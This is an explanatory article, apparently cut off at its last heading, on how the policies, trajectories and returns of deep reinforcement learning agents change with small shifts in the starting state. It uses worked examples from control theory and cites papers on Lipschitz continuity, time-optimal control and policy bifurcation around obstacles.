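# How deep reinforcement learning policies respond to small changes in the starting state

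## What does it mean for a policy to respond proportionally to a small change?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, such as a simulated robot, a video game or a real robot arm. At each time step the environment is in some state, which for a robot might be the angles and speeds of its joints. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The policy is the function that turns the state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to collect more reward.

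An episode begins in a starting state and ends when the task is over or time runs out. The states and actions along the way make up a trajectory, and the rewards along it add up to the return. Later rewards usually count for less because each further step multiplies a reward by a discount factor, gamma, between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a task with a single reward of 1 at the end. If gamma is 0.99, that reward is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Gamma also sets how far ahead the agent plans. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a gamma of 0.95 corresponds to planning about two seconds ahead. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a particular policy.

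Starting states come from a fixed distribution. For example, a simulator might put a robot in a standard pose and add a small random offset to each joint. The training objective does not guarantee that a slight change in the start within that range will change the actions, the path and the return only slightly. Murphy defines the best policy as the one with the highest value averaged over the starting states, and this average does not account for how much results differ between neighbouring starts. A policy that scores 100 from 99% of starts and 0 from the remaining 1% averages 99, so it beats a policy that scores 98 from every start.

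### Continuity and the Lipschitz constant

A function is continuous if the change in its output can be kept as small as one likes by making the change in its input small enough. The definition sets no limit on how small the input change may have to be, so a continuous policy can still react sharply to a small change. For example, suppose a steering policy takes a car's offset from the middle of the lane in metres, multiplies it by 1,000, and cuts the result off at −1 (full lock one way) and +1 (full lock the other way). This policy is continuous everywhere, but it swings from one full lock to the other as the car drifts two millimetres across the middle of the lane, which a passenger could not distinguish from an instant switch.

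The Lipschitz constant measures this. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, define it as the smallest L for which the distance between two outputs never exceeds L times the distance between the two inputs. For a policy with well-defined slopes, L is at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls a function a "contraction" if its constant is below 1, which means outputs are always closer together than inputs. The steering policy has a constant of 1,000, but if the offset is measured in millimetres instead, the constant is 1, so the number means little without its units.

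A constant can be global, valid for all pairs of inputs, or local, valid only within some neighbourhood. The steering policy's local constant is 1,000 inside a strip two millimetres wide and zero outside it. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, point out that no single global constant suits every region of the input space, and that imposing one can rule out the best policy. They also distinguish smoothness across neighbouring states from smoothness over time, meaning between one step's action and the next. A robot that jitters lacks smoothness over time, but it may or may not be sensitive to its starting state.

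Nearly every neural network in use has a finite Lipschitz constant. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) lists two mild conditions for this: the weights must be bounded, and the activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions between layers) must themselves be Lipschitz. Each layer then has its own constant, and the constants of stacked layers multiply. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives this product as an upper bound for the whole network, where each layer's constant is the most its weight matrix can stretch an input.

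The product of the layers' bounds grows quickly with depth. If four layers can each stretch a change by up to a factor of 10, the bound for the network is 10,000. A shift of 0.01 in the state could then change the action by up to 100, even though a robot's motors may only accept commands between −1 and 1. The true constant is usually much smaller. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says the product can be far too conservative because it doesn't use the limits on the slopes of common activation functions. Because the product can be so loose, *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) also computes a lower bound on the constant from the network's actual slopes around its data.

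So "the policy is continuous" is true of almost any network that outputs a motor command, and it promises very little. (An agent that must pick from a finite list, such as the buttons of a game controller, can only keep its choice or jump to another.)

### A system with one number for a state

Even with a modest Lipschitz constant, it remains mostly unclear how a small change in the starting state will affect later behavior. Each action changes the next state the policy receives, so a difference in one action can affect all the states and actions that follow.

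The smallest useful example has a single number x as its state, in the notation of control theory, where u stands for the action:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t)

With no action, x grows by 20% a step, like a pole tipping over. The task is to hold x near zero. A firm policy might use u = −0.5x, and a gentle one u = −0.1x. Under the firm policy, the next state is 1.2x − 0.5x = 0.7x, so two trajectories that start a distance d apart are 0.7d apart after one step and 0.49d apart after two. Under the gentle policy, the next state is 1.1x, so the gap grows by 10% at every step.

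| Two starts 0.01 apart | Firm, u = −0.5x | Gentle, u = −0.1x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lipschitz constant of the policy | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Difference in the first action | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Closed-loop factor | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Gap after 10 steps | 0.0003 | 0.026 |
| Gap after 50 steps | under a billionth | 1.2 |

The gentle policy's Lipschitz constant is five times smaller, but its trajectories are more sensitive to the starting state because its corrections are too weak to cancel the system's instability. A policy that does nothing has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and its trajectories are even more sensitive, with a factor of 1.2.

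Nor is a larger constant always better. For a policy u = −kx the factor is 1.2 − k, and gaps shrink only while k lies between 0.2 and 2.2. Beyond that the policy overshoots by more than it corrects. What matters for the trajectory is the constant of the loop, and the policy's own constant is one ingredient of it. (The logarithm of the loop's factor is this system's Lyapunov exponent, the usual measure of how fast trajectories separate.)

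### Action, trajectory, return, success

Four things could vary smoothly with the starting state. The example already distinguishes two of them, since the gentle policy looks better on the first action but much worse on the trajectory.

A policy can earn steady rewards while its movements remain unpredictable, so Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the states and the rewards separately. Discounting makes the return less sensitive to the starting state because it reduces the weight of later steps, where the gap between trajectories is widest. Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, treat the policy as part of the environment and examine the Lipschitz constant L of the closed loop. If gamma times L is below 1 and the reward is itself Lipschitz, then the return is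 Lipschitz in the starting state.

Suppose that the reward at each step is minus the distance of x from zero, and that gamma is 0.9. For the gentle policy, gamma times L is 0.99, which just meets the condition of being below 1. Two starts 0.01 apart, on the same side of zero, then differ by 1.0 in return, compared with 0.027 under the firm policy. The gentle policy's return is Lipschitz even though its trajectories diverge, but the Lipschitz constant is 100.

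When gamma is 0.99, the product is 1.089 and the guarantee no longer holds. For systems whose states stay within bounds, Harder and Peitz still prove a weaker property, Hölder continuity, which means that the difference in return is at most a constant times a power of the distance between the starts, with an exponent below 1. The exponent is ln(1/gamma)/ln L, here about 0.105, so halving the bound on the difference in return requires starts about 700 times closer together.

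Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, use a very similar system to show that this is not an artefact of the proof. They confine the state to the range from −1 to 1 and penalise its distance from zero at every step. If we apply the gentle policy's factor of 1.1 to this system, with gamma at 0.99, a start at exactly zero incurs no penalty. A start at 0.01 drifts out to the limit and incurs a total discounted penalty of about 68, out of a possible 100. Even a start at 0.0001 incurs about 42. The steepness is local, however. Starts at 0.50 and 0.51 both reach the limit after eight steps, and their total penalties differ by only about 0.11.

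Real episodes end, and over a fixed number of steps the return is Lipschitz if the rewards and dynamics are, regardless of the factor by which the loop multiplies a difference at each step. As with continuity, the return can have this property and still change a lot after a small change in the starting state. For 50 steps at a gamma of 0.99, the formula in *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a constant of about 3.3 for the firm policy and about 790 for the gentle one.

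Bounding the loop's constant from the constants of its parts can mislead. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves that the return is Lipschitz if gamma × (state constant + policy constant × action constant) is below 1, where the state and action constants measure how strongly the next state depends on the current state and on the action. In the example, the sum in brackets is 1.7 for the firm policy and 1.3 for the gentle one, but the true factors are 0.7 and 1.1, so ranking the policies by this bound would put them in the wrong order. The theorem is correct, but its bound must also hold when actions widen the gap, whereas a good controller's actions narrow it.

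Harder and Peitz give a more extreme example. The state x is a number between 0 and 1, the next state is the action times 4x(1−x), and the policy always outputs 1. This policy is as smooth as possible because its Lipschitz constant is zero. Yet when the reward is x and gamma is at least 0.5, the return as a function of the starting state is so jagged that it has no slope at any point. Adding a little random noise at every step makes it differentiable.

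*Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) shows with a two-action example that when a policy is discontinuous, its value function may be too. The size of the jump in return depends on how much the two actions' values differ at the point where the policy switches between them. If the values are equal there, the action changes abruptly but the return does not.

Success or failure is the least smooth of the four. Unless all starts have the same outcome, a boundary separates those that succeed from those that fail, and two starts on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together. Suppose a run succeeds if x is still within 1 of zero after 50 steps. Under the gentle policy, a start at 0.008 succeeds and a start at 0.009 fails. The firm policy's boundary is tens of millions of units from zero. The probability of success can change gradually from one side to the other only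 when the outcome depends partly on chance.

### Shifted states and mistaken readings

Moving a robot arm a centimetre off its mark changes the state, whereas a sensor error of a centimetre changes only the reading. The network may receive identical numbers in the two cases, and it then outputs the same first action. What follows differs, because the action fits the arm's real position only when the reading is correct. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies mistaken readings, using the example of a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position and may hit a wall. In the paper's formal model, the policy acts on the altered observation while the environment carries on from the true state.

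In the one-number system, a wrong reading affects the state only through the action, so its first effect is the error times the policy's Lipschitz constant. A single reading that is off by 0.01 displaces the next state by 0.005 under the firm policy and by 0.001 under the gentle one. The smaller constant helps at first, but five steps after the bad reading, the gentle policy's displacement is the larger of the two, and it keeps growing.

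If every reading is off by the same 0.01, the state under the firm policy no longer returns to where it would have been, but settles about 0.017 away. Under the gentle policy, it is about 1.2 away after 50 steps. With a very firm policy, k = 2, gaps still shrink to 0.8 of their size at each step, but a badly timed run of errors no larger than 0.01 can push the state 0.1 off course. The best policy for resisting a shifted start can therefore differ from the best policy for resisting sensor noise.

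Published tests of robustness mix these cases. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that separates them. It can disturb what the agent observes, the action it sends or the environment itself, either at every step, once an episode or at intervals. With a simulated four-legged robot, disturbing the observed state every 100 steps reduced performance more than disturbing it every 500. That kind of test measures how well the policy copes with repeated false readings, whereas a shifted start is a single, real change of state that the sensors report correctly. Young and Pugeault's experiments come much closer to a shifted start because they perturb the state once and then leave the system alone.

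## Is the best policy for a task a continuous function of the state?

Training moves a policy towards the best one for its task. If the best action changes abruptly between neighbouring states, a network that closely approximates the best policy must also change its action steeply there. Better training will not remove this sensitivity, because it comes from the task.

### The maximum theorem

In 1959 the mathematician Claude Berge proved the maximum theorem, which describes how the solution of an optimisation problem changes as the problem changes. In a control task, the problem is to pick the action a that maximises Q(s, a), the return from taking a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The theorem requires Q to be continuous in the state and action together, and the set of available actions to be compact and to change only gradually from state to state. For a motor, compactness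 means that its commands have limits and that it can reach them.

Under these conditions, the optimal value, which is Q at the best action, is a continuous function of the state. The best action may not be continuous, but if a sequence of states approaches s and their best actions approach some action a, then a is one of the best actions in s. For example, if "left" is the best action in every state slightly to one side of s and "right" is the best in every state slightly to the other, then both are best in s. The best action can therefore jump only in a state where two or more actions tie for best, so if every state has exactly one best action, the best policy is continuous.

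Q includes the optimal value of the next state, so its continuity depends on the optimal value being continuous. Value iteration, a standard way to compute the optimal value, lets us prove this without assuming it. It starts with a guess of zero everywhere and repeatedly replaces it with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted guess for the next state. If the reward and the next state depend continuously on the state and the action, every guess is continuous by the maximum theorem. After n rounds the error is at most gammaⁿ/(1 − gamma) times the largest reward, a bound that *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) uses in the same kind of argument. The bound is the same in every state, so the limit, which is the optimal value, is also continuous. This holds for any gamma below 1, however quickly trajectories diverge.

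A reward for reaching a goal breaks the first condition, because the agent gets all of it or none. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a swimmer who earns a reward for reaching a point upstream. If the reward is large enough, the best policy is to swim upstream at full strength from everywhere, so the policy is constant and therefore continuous. The optimal value, however, is a staircase. It is multiplied by gamma wherever the swimmer needs one more step to arrive, a drop of 1% when gamma is 0.99. Adding random noise to the movement, with a standard deviation of 3% of the strongest stroke, removed the jumps but left slopes much steeper than the overall slope of the staircase.

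### A single best action

The linear-quadratic regulator is the standard example of a task with one best action in every state. The next state is a linear function of the state and the action, and the cost is quadratic. For the one-number system of the previous section, x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t), the cost of a step could be x² + Ru², where R sets the price of effort. Without discounting, the lowest total cost from x has the form Px², so the agent picks u to minimise

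x² + Ru² + P(1.2x + u)²

This is a parabola in u with a single lowest point at u = −Kx, where K = 1.2P/(R + P). If the state changes, the lowest point moves in proportion. The minimum value must again equal Px², so P must satisfy P = 1 + 1.44RP/(R + P).

For R = 1, this gives a P of about 1.95 and a K of 0.79, which is the best policy's Lipschitz constant. The gap between two trajectories then shrinks to 0.41 of its size at each step. Raising R, the weight on effort, to 100 lowers K to 0.38 and raises the factor to 0.82. For any R, K stays between 0.36 and 1.2 and the factor stays below 0.84. The best policy is therefore always stronger than the gentle policy of the previous section, whose trajectories drifted apart.

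Limits on the motor do not introduce jumps here. If u must lie between −1 and 1, the cost over a fixed number of steps is still strictly convex in u, so there is still only one best force. That force changes continuously with the state until it reaches a limit, and then it stays there.

### Full force one way or the other

Jumps appear in the best policy when the objective penalizes time but not effort. One example is a block on a frictionless track, with position y and velocity v, that the agent can push with any force between −1 and 1. The goal is to bring the block to rest at y = 0 as soon as possible. Engineers call this system the double integrator, and textbooks such as MIT's *Underactuated Robotics* use it to introduce time-optimal control. *Analytic Solution of the Time-Optimal Control of a Double Integrator* (2019) collects the known solution for every starting state.

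The best policy uses full force until the block arrives. The lecture notes *Time-optimal control* give it as a short program that computes y + v|v|/2 and pushes with −1 if the result is positive and +1 if it is negative. Engineers call such a policy bang-bang, and trained agents often learn policies that are nearly bang-bang.

Starting from rest at a distance d from the target, the block accelerates over the first half of the distance and brakes over the second. At an acceleration of 1, each half takes √d seconds, so the total is 2√d. The best first force is −1 from 1 cm to the right of the target and +1 from 1 cm to the left. These are the two most different forces available, but both trips take 0.2 seconds. The time needed to reach the target is continuous and falls to zero at the target.

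The trip time 2√d, however, isn't Lipschitz, because its slope grows without limit as the distance d approaches zero. Cutting the distance by a factor of 10,000 cuts the time by a factor of only 100, and a trip of one micrometre still takes 0.002 seconds.

The best force also reverses direction for a moving block. Suppose the block is 0.50 m to the right of the target and approaches it at 1 m/s. Braking at full force stops it exactly on the target after 1 second. From 0.51 m at the same speed, the best plan is to accelerate for 5 milliseconds and then brake, which takes 1.01 seconds. From 0.49 m, the block can't stop in time, so it overshoots by 1 cm and has to come back, which takes 1.2 seconds in total.

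The plans that start from 0.50 m and 0.51 m begin with opposite forces but differ for only 5 milliseconds. The tie that the maximum theorem requires is hard to see in continuous time because a force that acts for only an instant doesn't affect the arrival time. If we treat the whole plan as the action, the best plan changes gradually even though its first force jumps.

*Continuity of the Value Function in Sparse Optimal Control* (Ikeda and Nagahara, 2014) proves a similar result for a different goal: bringing a linear system to zero by a deadline with the motor on for as little time as possible. Under the paper's assumptions, the best control takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, but the value function, which is the minimum motor-on time, is continuous in the starting state. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the state x changes at the rate x + 2u, where u is the control, and the deadline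 is 5 seconds. The motor's direction flips as the starting state crosses zero, but a start 0.01 from zero needs only 5 milliseconds of force. The required time rises by 0.5 seconds per unit of distance near zero, and by about 74 seconds per unit at a distance of 1.987, the furthest start from which the system can still meet the deadline. The action therefore jumps far from where the value function is steepest.

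### What a jump at a tie costs

Suppose a point can move either way along a line at a speed of 1, with goals at −1 and +1. Its return is minus the time it takes to reach a goal. From a position x between the goals, the best policy heads for the nearer one and arrives after a time of 1 − |x|. From −0.001 and +0.001, it goes to goals two units apart, and each trip takes 0.999. Choosing the wrong goal from +0.001 takes only 0.002 longer. Many tasks contain ties like this, such as whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right.

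A trained policy may switch in the wrong place. If it switches at 0.1, a start just below 0.1 goes left and takes 1.1, while a start just above goes right and takes 0.9. The return therefore jumps by 0.2, the difference in value between the two choices. If the optimal value is continuous, a jump in the return points to an error in the policy, but a jump in the action alone does not.

Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, calculate a minimum distance from a state to such a switch. They divide the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, by twice the Lipschitz constant of Q. Within that distance the best action cannot change, because its value can fall by at most half the gap and another action's value can rise by at most half the gap. In the two-goal task, if the action is the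 choice of goal, the gap is 2|x| and the constant is 1, so the formula gives |x|, which is exactly the distance to the tie.

Although the return hardly changes at a tie, the path may depend on details as small as how often the controller reads the state. Pham, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Discretization Error from Regularized Reinforcement Learning to Continuous-Time Stochastic Control*, construct a task in which the best direction along a line alternates between right and left in a pattern that repeats every h units. Under continuous control, the state never gets more than h/4 from its start. The state moves at speed 1, so a controller that reads it only every h seconds always reads it at the same point in the pattern and moves right forever. The returns in the two cases hardly differ.

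### How steep the optimal value can be

Continuity of the optimal value does not bound how much the return changes for a given shift of the start. To get a bound, one assumes a Lipschitz decision process, in which the reward and the next state are Lipschitz, with constants L_r and L_p respectively. L_p is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states when the agent takes the same action in both. If the next state is random, the distance after the step is between two probability distributions, measured by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other.

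Hinderer (2005), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Value Functions in Markovian Decision Processes*, developed tools for this kind of analysis. The course notes *Lipschitz MDPs* draw on his work to prove that if gamma × L_p is below 1, the optimal value is Lipschitz with a constant of at most

L_r / (1 − gamma × L_p)

The proof follows value iteration. If the current guess of the value function has Lipschitz constant L, then an agent that copies the best action of a neighbouring state loses at most L_r + gamma × L_p × L per unit of distance. Repeating this step from a guess of zero gives the series L_r(1 + gamma L_p + (gamma L_p)² + …), which has a finite sum only if gamma L_p < 1.

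The proof only requires copying an action from one state to another, so the policy's Lipschitz constant does not appear in the result. The optimal value can therefore be Lipschitz even when the best policy has a jump. Rachelson and Lagoudakis's bound for a given policy, like the one in the previous section, does include the policy's constant, so it cannot apply to a policy with a jump.

The condition for the optimal value allows very little expansion when gamma is close to 1:

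| Gamma | L_p must stay below | Steps for a gap to double at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.111 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 1.053 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 1.0101 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1.0010 | 693 |

At a gamma of 0.99, the condition allows the distance between two neighbouring states to grow by at most about 1% per step. When a controller acting 50 times a second balances a one-metre pole with a weight at its tip, the distance between two nearly upright positions can grow by about 6.5% per step under the same action. Even when the condition holds, the bound may be too large to be useful. It is 100 L_r if L_p is 1, and 10,000 L_r if L_p is 1.01.

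*Lipschitz MDPs* works through a stock-keeping problem in which L_p is exactly 1, because one extra item in stock today leaves one extra item tomorrow. With a gamma of 0.9, a purchase price of 1, and costs of 2 for each item left over and 5 for each item short, the bound is 60. The true constant is 20, which applies to very large stocks, where an extra item costs 2 at every step for a very long time.

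*DeepMDP* (2019), which studies how to learn simplified models of an environment, assumes the same condition throughout. Rachelson and Lagoudakis point out that violating it only removes the guarantee. The system x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) violates it for any gamma above 0.83. If force is unlimited and carries no penalty, the agent can still cancel any offset in one step. With a reward of minus the distance from zero, the optimal value is −|x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 at every gamma. The bound does not account for this correction because its proof uses the same action in both states. Without any correction, the value function can be steep, as it was around x = 0 under the gentle policy at a gamma of 0.99.

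Noise can provide a bound that doesn't depend on gamma. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) considers the best achievable probability of ever reaching a goal, without discounting. Suppose shifting the state by a small distance changes the probability of any set of next states by at most L times that distance. If neighbouring states also offer the same actions, the best probability of success is Lipschitz with constant L. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the one-number system gives an L of about 4.8. A shift of 0.01 outside the goal then changes the best probability of success by less than 5 percentage points. A system without noise can't meet this condition if neighbouring states lead to different next states, because the probability of landing on a particular next state then drops from 1 to 0.

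### Contact with the ground

In walking and grasping, unlike in these examples, the next state may not depend continuously on the current one, because forces change abruptly when a foot or finger touches something. *Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems* (Banjanin and Burden, 2017) simulates a two-legged robot, seen from the side, whose body can tilt. The cost functions are smooth, since they add the squared error in the final body angle to a penalty on squared effort, but the best policies still have kinks and jumps.

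In the touchdown manoeuvre, the robot starts in the air, and the run ends when its body reaches its lowest point. The agent chooses one force for the left leg when only the left foot is down, and another for the right leg when only the right foot is down. The starting tilt determines which foot lands first, and that leg's force acts alone until the other foot lands. As the tilt approaches the angle at which both feet land together, the time between landings shrinks to zero. The final body angle is therefore a continuous function of the starting tilt at that point, but its slope changes abruptly. The best forces and the optimal cost are also continuous there, with a kink.

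In the liftoff manoeuvre, the robot starts with both feet on the ground, and the run ends when its body reaches its highest point. The agent chooses the torque on the body while both feet are down. When one foot leaves the ground, the controller increases the force in the other leg, which delays that leg's liftoff. The order in which the feet leave determines which leg pushes for longer, so the final body angle jumps at starting states where the order changes. The best torque and the optimal cost jump there too. The maximum theorem does not apply, because the outcome of a fixed action is discontinuous in the state. This jump is worse than one at a tie between actions, because the best achievable result is worse on one side of it than on the other.

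The kinks and jumps remained when Banjanin and Burden varied the parameters of the model and the cost functions. Both examples rely on a controller that changes its forces when a foot touches or leaves the ground. Rigidly connected legs can produce jumps without such a controller, because the impact of one foot instantly changes the velocity of the other.

The states that lead two feet to land at exactly the same moment typically have measure zero, so a randomly drawn start has zero probability of being one of them. Banjanin and Burden argue that these states still matter because the number of boundaries grows very quickly with the complexity of the behaviour. If n feet land almost together in each stride, they can land in n! orders, and k strides allow up to (n!)^k sequences. Each sequence can have its own smooth piece of the cost function. Four feet and five strides give nearly 8 million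 pieces. The number of dimensions of the state space stays the same, so the pieces must be packed more tightly as their number grows.

The reply is right about distance. Lines drawn a millimetre apart on a sheet of paper have no area, but every point on the sheet is within half a millimetre of one. A robot whose start varies by a centimetre would cross many such lines. But (n!)^k is only an upper limit on the number of pieces, and Banjanin and Burden acknowledge that they cannot describe in general how the pieces fit together. The count also doesn't distinguish kinks from jumps. Crossing a kink only changes the slope, so a small shift in the start still has a small effect.

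### Making the jump gradual with randomness

Many deep reinforcement learning methods use entropy regularisation, which rewards the policy for being random so that the agent keeps exploring during training. They add a bonus of λ times the entropy of the action probabilities, where entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. This changes the best policy from a single action in each state to a distribution over actions.

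Pham and colleagues show the effect with a problem in which the state rolls downhill on a landscape while random noise shakes it. The agent sets the strength of the noise between a minimum and 1, and the cost is the state's height. Without the bonus, the best policy uses the minimum noise wherever the optimal cost curves upwards, as in a valley, and the maximum wherever it curves downwards, so the policy jumps where the curvature changes sign. With the bonus, the probability of a noise level u is proportional to exp(−curvature × u/λ). All levels are equally likely where the curvature is zero, and low levels gradually become more likely as the curvature increases, so the best policy is continuous as a distribution.

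The policy may still be very steep. For problems in which the agent does not control the noise, Pham and colleagues prove that the action probabilities are Lipschitz in the state, with a bound of the form exp(C/λ) for some constant C. Halving λ squares this bound, so if C were 1, it would rise from about 22,000 at λ = 0.1 to nearly 500 million at λ = 0.05. A larger λ makes the policy smoother but also worse at the original task, by an amount at most of order λ|ln λ|. When the agent acts only at intervals of h, their bound on the slope of the logarithm of the probabilities is proportional to 1/(λ√h), so it doubles if the agent acts four times as often.

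In the two-goal task, the policy changes much less steeply with the state than the exponential bound allows. If the agent chooses a goal once, at the start, with the entropy bonus, it goes right with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2x/λ)), whose steepest slope is 1/(2λ). At λ = 0.01, the agent goes right 88% of the time from x = 0.01 and 12% of the time from x = −0.01. Sometimes choosing the further goal lowers its return by at most 0.003 on average, from any start.

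Only the action probabilities are continuous here. From x = 0.001 the agent goes right 55% of the time, so two runs from the same start can end at opposite goals. After training, developers often make the agent always take its most likely action, which in this task restores the full jump at zero.

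## Are there tasks that no continuous policy can solve?

When two actions are equally good, a policy can jump from one to the other without lowering its return, but smoothing out the jump can lower it. A continuous policy that steers left from one state and right from a nearby one must output every steering angle in between, including straight ahead, which may lead into an obstacle. For some tasks, this rules out every continuous policy.

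### A point on a circle

No continuous policy without memory can bring a point on a circle to a target from every starting position and keep it there. Let the point's angle θ run anticlockwise from 0 at the target to 2π, which is the target again, and let the policy set the velocity u(θ), with positive values for anticlockwise motion. Just past 0, u must be negative to bring the point back, and just short of 2π, it must be positive. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous u must be zero somewhere in between. A point that starts there never moves, because a policy without memory keeps giving the same output. *PUMA* (2023), a paper on training robots to imitate demonstrated movements, describes the same problem at the position opposite the goal, where a continuous system has to come to rest because it can't switch direction instantly.

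An exception is the continuous policy u = 1 − cos θ, which moves the point anticlockwise everywhere except at the target, so the point approaches the target from every start. But if something nudges the point slightly past the target, the point travels all the way around the circle again.

The policy u = −sin θ has its extra resting point at θ = π, opposite the target. With speeds in radians per second, the system takes 3.0 seconds to come within 0.1 radians of the target from a quarter of the way round, 8.3 seconds from 0.01 radians away from the opposite point, and 17.5 seconds from a millionth of a radian away from that point. With a 10-second deadline, about one start in 1,700 fails. A policy that takes the shorter way at a constant 1 radian per second needs at most π seconds from anywhere, but its output jumps from −1 to +1 at the opposite point.

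We can also follow all the starts at once. They form a loop, like a rubber band around a pipe. A continuous policy can stretch this loop but not break it, so at any later time the loop still covers the whole circle, and the trajectory from some start is at the opposite point. This remains true if the policy also depends on time.

Control engineers have long known about this obstruction. Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback*, explain that when there are obstacles, any continuous controller that depends only on the state has extra resting points. One response is to accept "almost global" stability, which *Global Attitude Synchronization for Heterogeneous Multi-agent Systems on SO(3)* (2025) defines as reaching the target from all starts except a set of measure zero. *A New Type of Axis-Angle Attitude Control Law for Rotational Systems* (2025) argues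 that this is enough in practice, because any disturbance moves a rotating body off its extra resting point. However, Berkane and colleagues cite a theorem that an adversary can make such a point stable with arbitrarily small disturbances. Random disturbances are more helpful, but the times above show that escaping can still take a while.

### Loops of starts around an obstacle

*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) extends the rubber-band argument to tasks with obstacles. It uses "policy bifurcation" to mean an abrupt change of action between neighbouring states. In these tasks, the policy must never let the system enter a forbidden region and must bring it into a goal region by time T. The proofs assume that the next movement is a Lipschitz function of the state and the action, and that any loop in the goal region can shrink to a point without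 crossing the forbidden region.

Suppose a Lipschitz policy succeeds from every starting state, and consider a loop of starting states. Later states depend continuously on the starting state, so the loop stays in one piece as the system runs. It never crosses the forbidden region, because every trajectory is safe. At time T the whole loop lies in the goal region, where it can shrink to a point. The loop can therefore be moved and shrunk to a point without crossing an obstacle, which is impossible if it surrounds an obstacle in the plane.

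The infeasibility theorem follows. If the set of starts contains a loop that cannot shrink to a point without crossing the forbidden region, no Lipschitz policy can be both safe and successful from every start. For example, no such policy exists for a cleaning robot that may start anywhere around a pillar and must return to its dock by a deadline. The robot could stay safe by stopping in front of the pillar, but then it wouldn't reach the dock.

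The suboptimality theorem covers tasks where all starts lie on one side of the obstacle. Suppose the best plan sends a car left from some starts and right from others. We can then draw a loop that follows a left-hand trajectory to the goal, crosses the goal region, returns along a right-hand trajectory, and passes through the starts to where it began. This loop surrounds the obstacle, so no continuous policy can produce all these trajectories. A continuous policy can still be safe by always passing on the left, but cars that start on the right then take a longer route.

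Zou and colleagues describe their conditions as common in real control tasks. Obstacles on the route are common, but starting states all the way around an obstacle are less so. For a car that always approaches from behind, the theorems show only that a continuous policy must give up some performance.

The theorems also don't cover a ball-shaped obstacle in three dimensions, because a loop can slip over a ball. The obstruction that Berkane and colleagues describe still applies, because a sphere of starting states around the ball cannot shrink to a point without crossing the ball, just as a loop around a pillar cannot shrink to a point without crossing the pillar.

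### Driving straight on

Zou and colleagues tested continuous policies on two simulated driving tasks. In "Bypass", a car has to get around a stationary obstacle in its path. In "Encounter", it has to pass in front of a vehicle approaching from the left or let that vehicle go first. They trained the policies with two standard methods, soft actor-critic (SAC) and a variant that predicts a distribution of returns (DSAC), and compared them with their own method, multimodal policy optimization (MUPO). MUPO's network outputs two candidate actions with a probability for each. The car takes the more probable one, so its action can change abruptly when the state changes slightly.

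All the policies steered left from the left side of the road and right from the right side. Near the centre, SAC and DSAC output an action between these two, so they drove straight on. In Encounter, they likewise chose accelerations between speeding up and braking. MUPO was the only policy that switched abruptly from one action to the other.

The team then started the car in Bypass at +0.01, 0.00 and −0.01 metres from the centre line. MUPO's steering changed sharply between these starts, sending the car around different sides of the obstacle. DSAC's steering changed only gradually. Zou and colleagues report that such a policy inevitably violates the safety constraint somewhere between the two routes, but this is true only if the policy uses both routes. A continuous policy that always went left would avoid the collision, though training had not produced one.

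The problem also appeared on hardware. A Geekplus M200 mobile robot drove at 0.3 m/s towards a square obstacle in the middle of its path. With a continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when starting to one side but hit it when starting in the centre. With the MUPO policy, it avoided the obstacle from every tested position. The test doesn't show how often the failure would occur in use.

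During training, DSAC had looked as good as MUPO. Both earned similar returns and seemed to satisfy the constraints in evaluations from random starts. A simple model shows how that can happen. Suppose a car moves forward at speed 1 towards an obstacle 2 units ahead that extends 0.25 units to either side of the centre line. The policy sets the sideways speed to k times the car's distance from the centre line, up to a limit of 1. Any start exactly on the centre line leads to a collision, whatever the value of k. If starts are spread evenly up to 1 unit either side, the results are:

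| Steepness k | Starts that collide | Chance that 1,000 random tests find no collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.4% | Under one in a billion |
| 2 | 0.46% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.0012% | 99% |

A steeper policy is safer, but its remaining failures are harder to find by random testing, although a single test from the centre line would find one. The policy works here by pushing neighbouring trajectories apart. With k at 5, the car's offset grows by a factor of about 150 in each unit of time until the limit applies. The same growth would be a fault in the earlier task of holding x near zero.

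### Noise at the boundary

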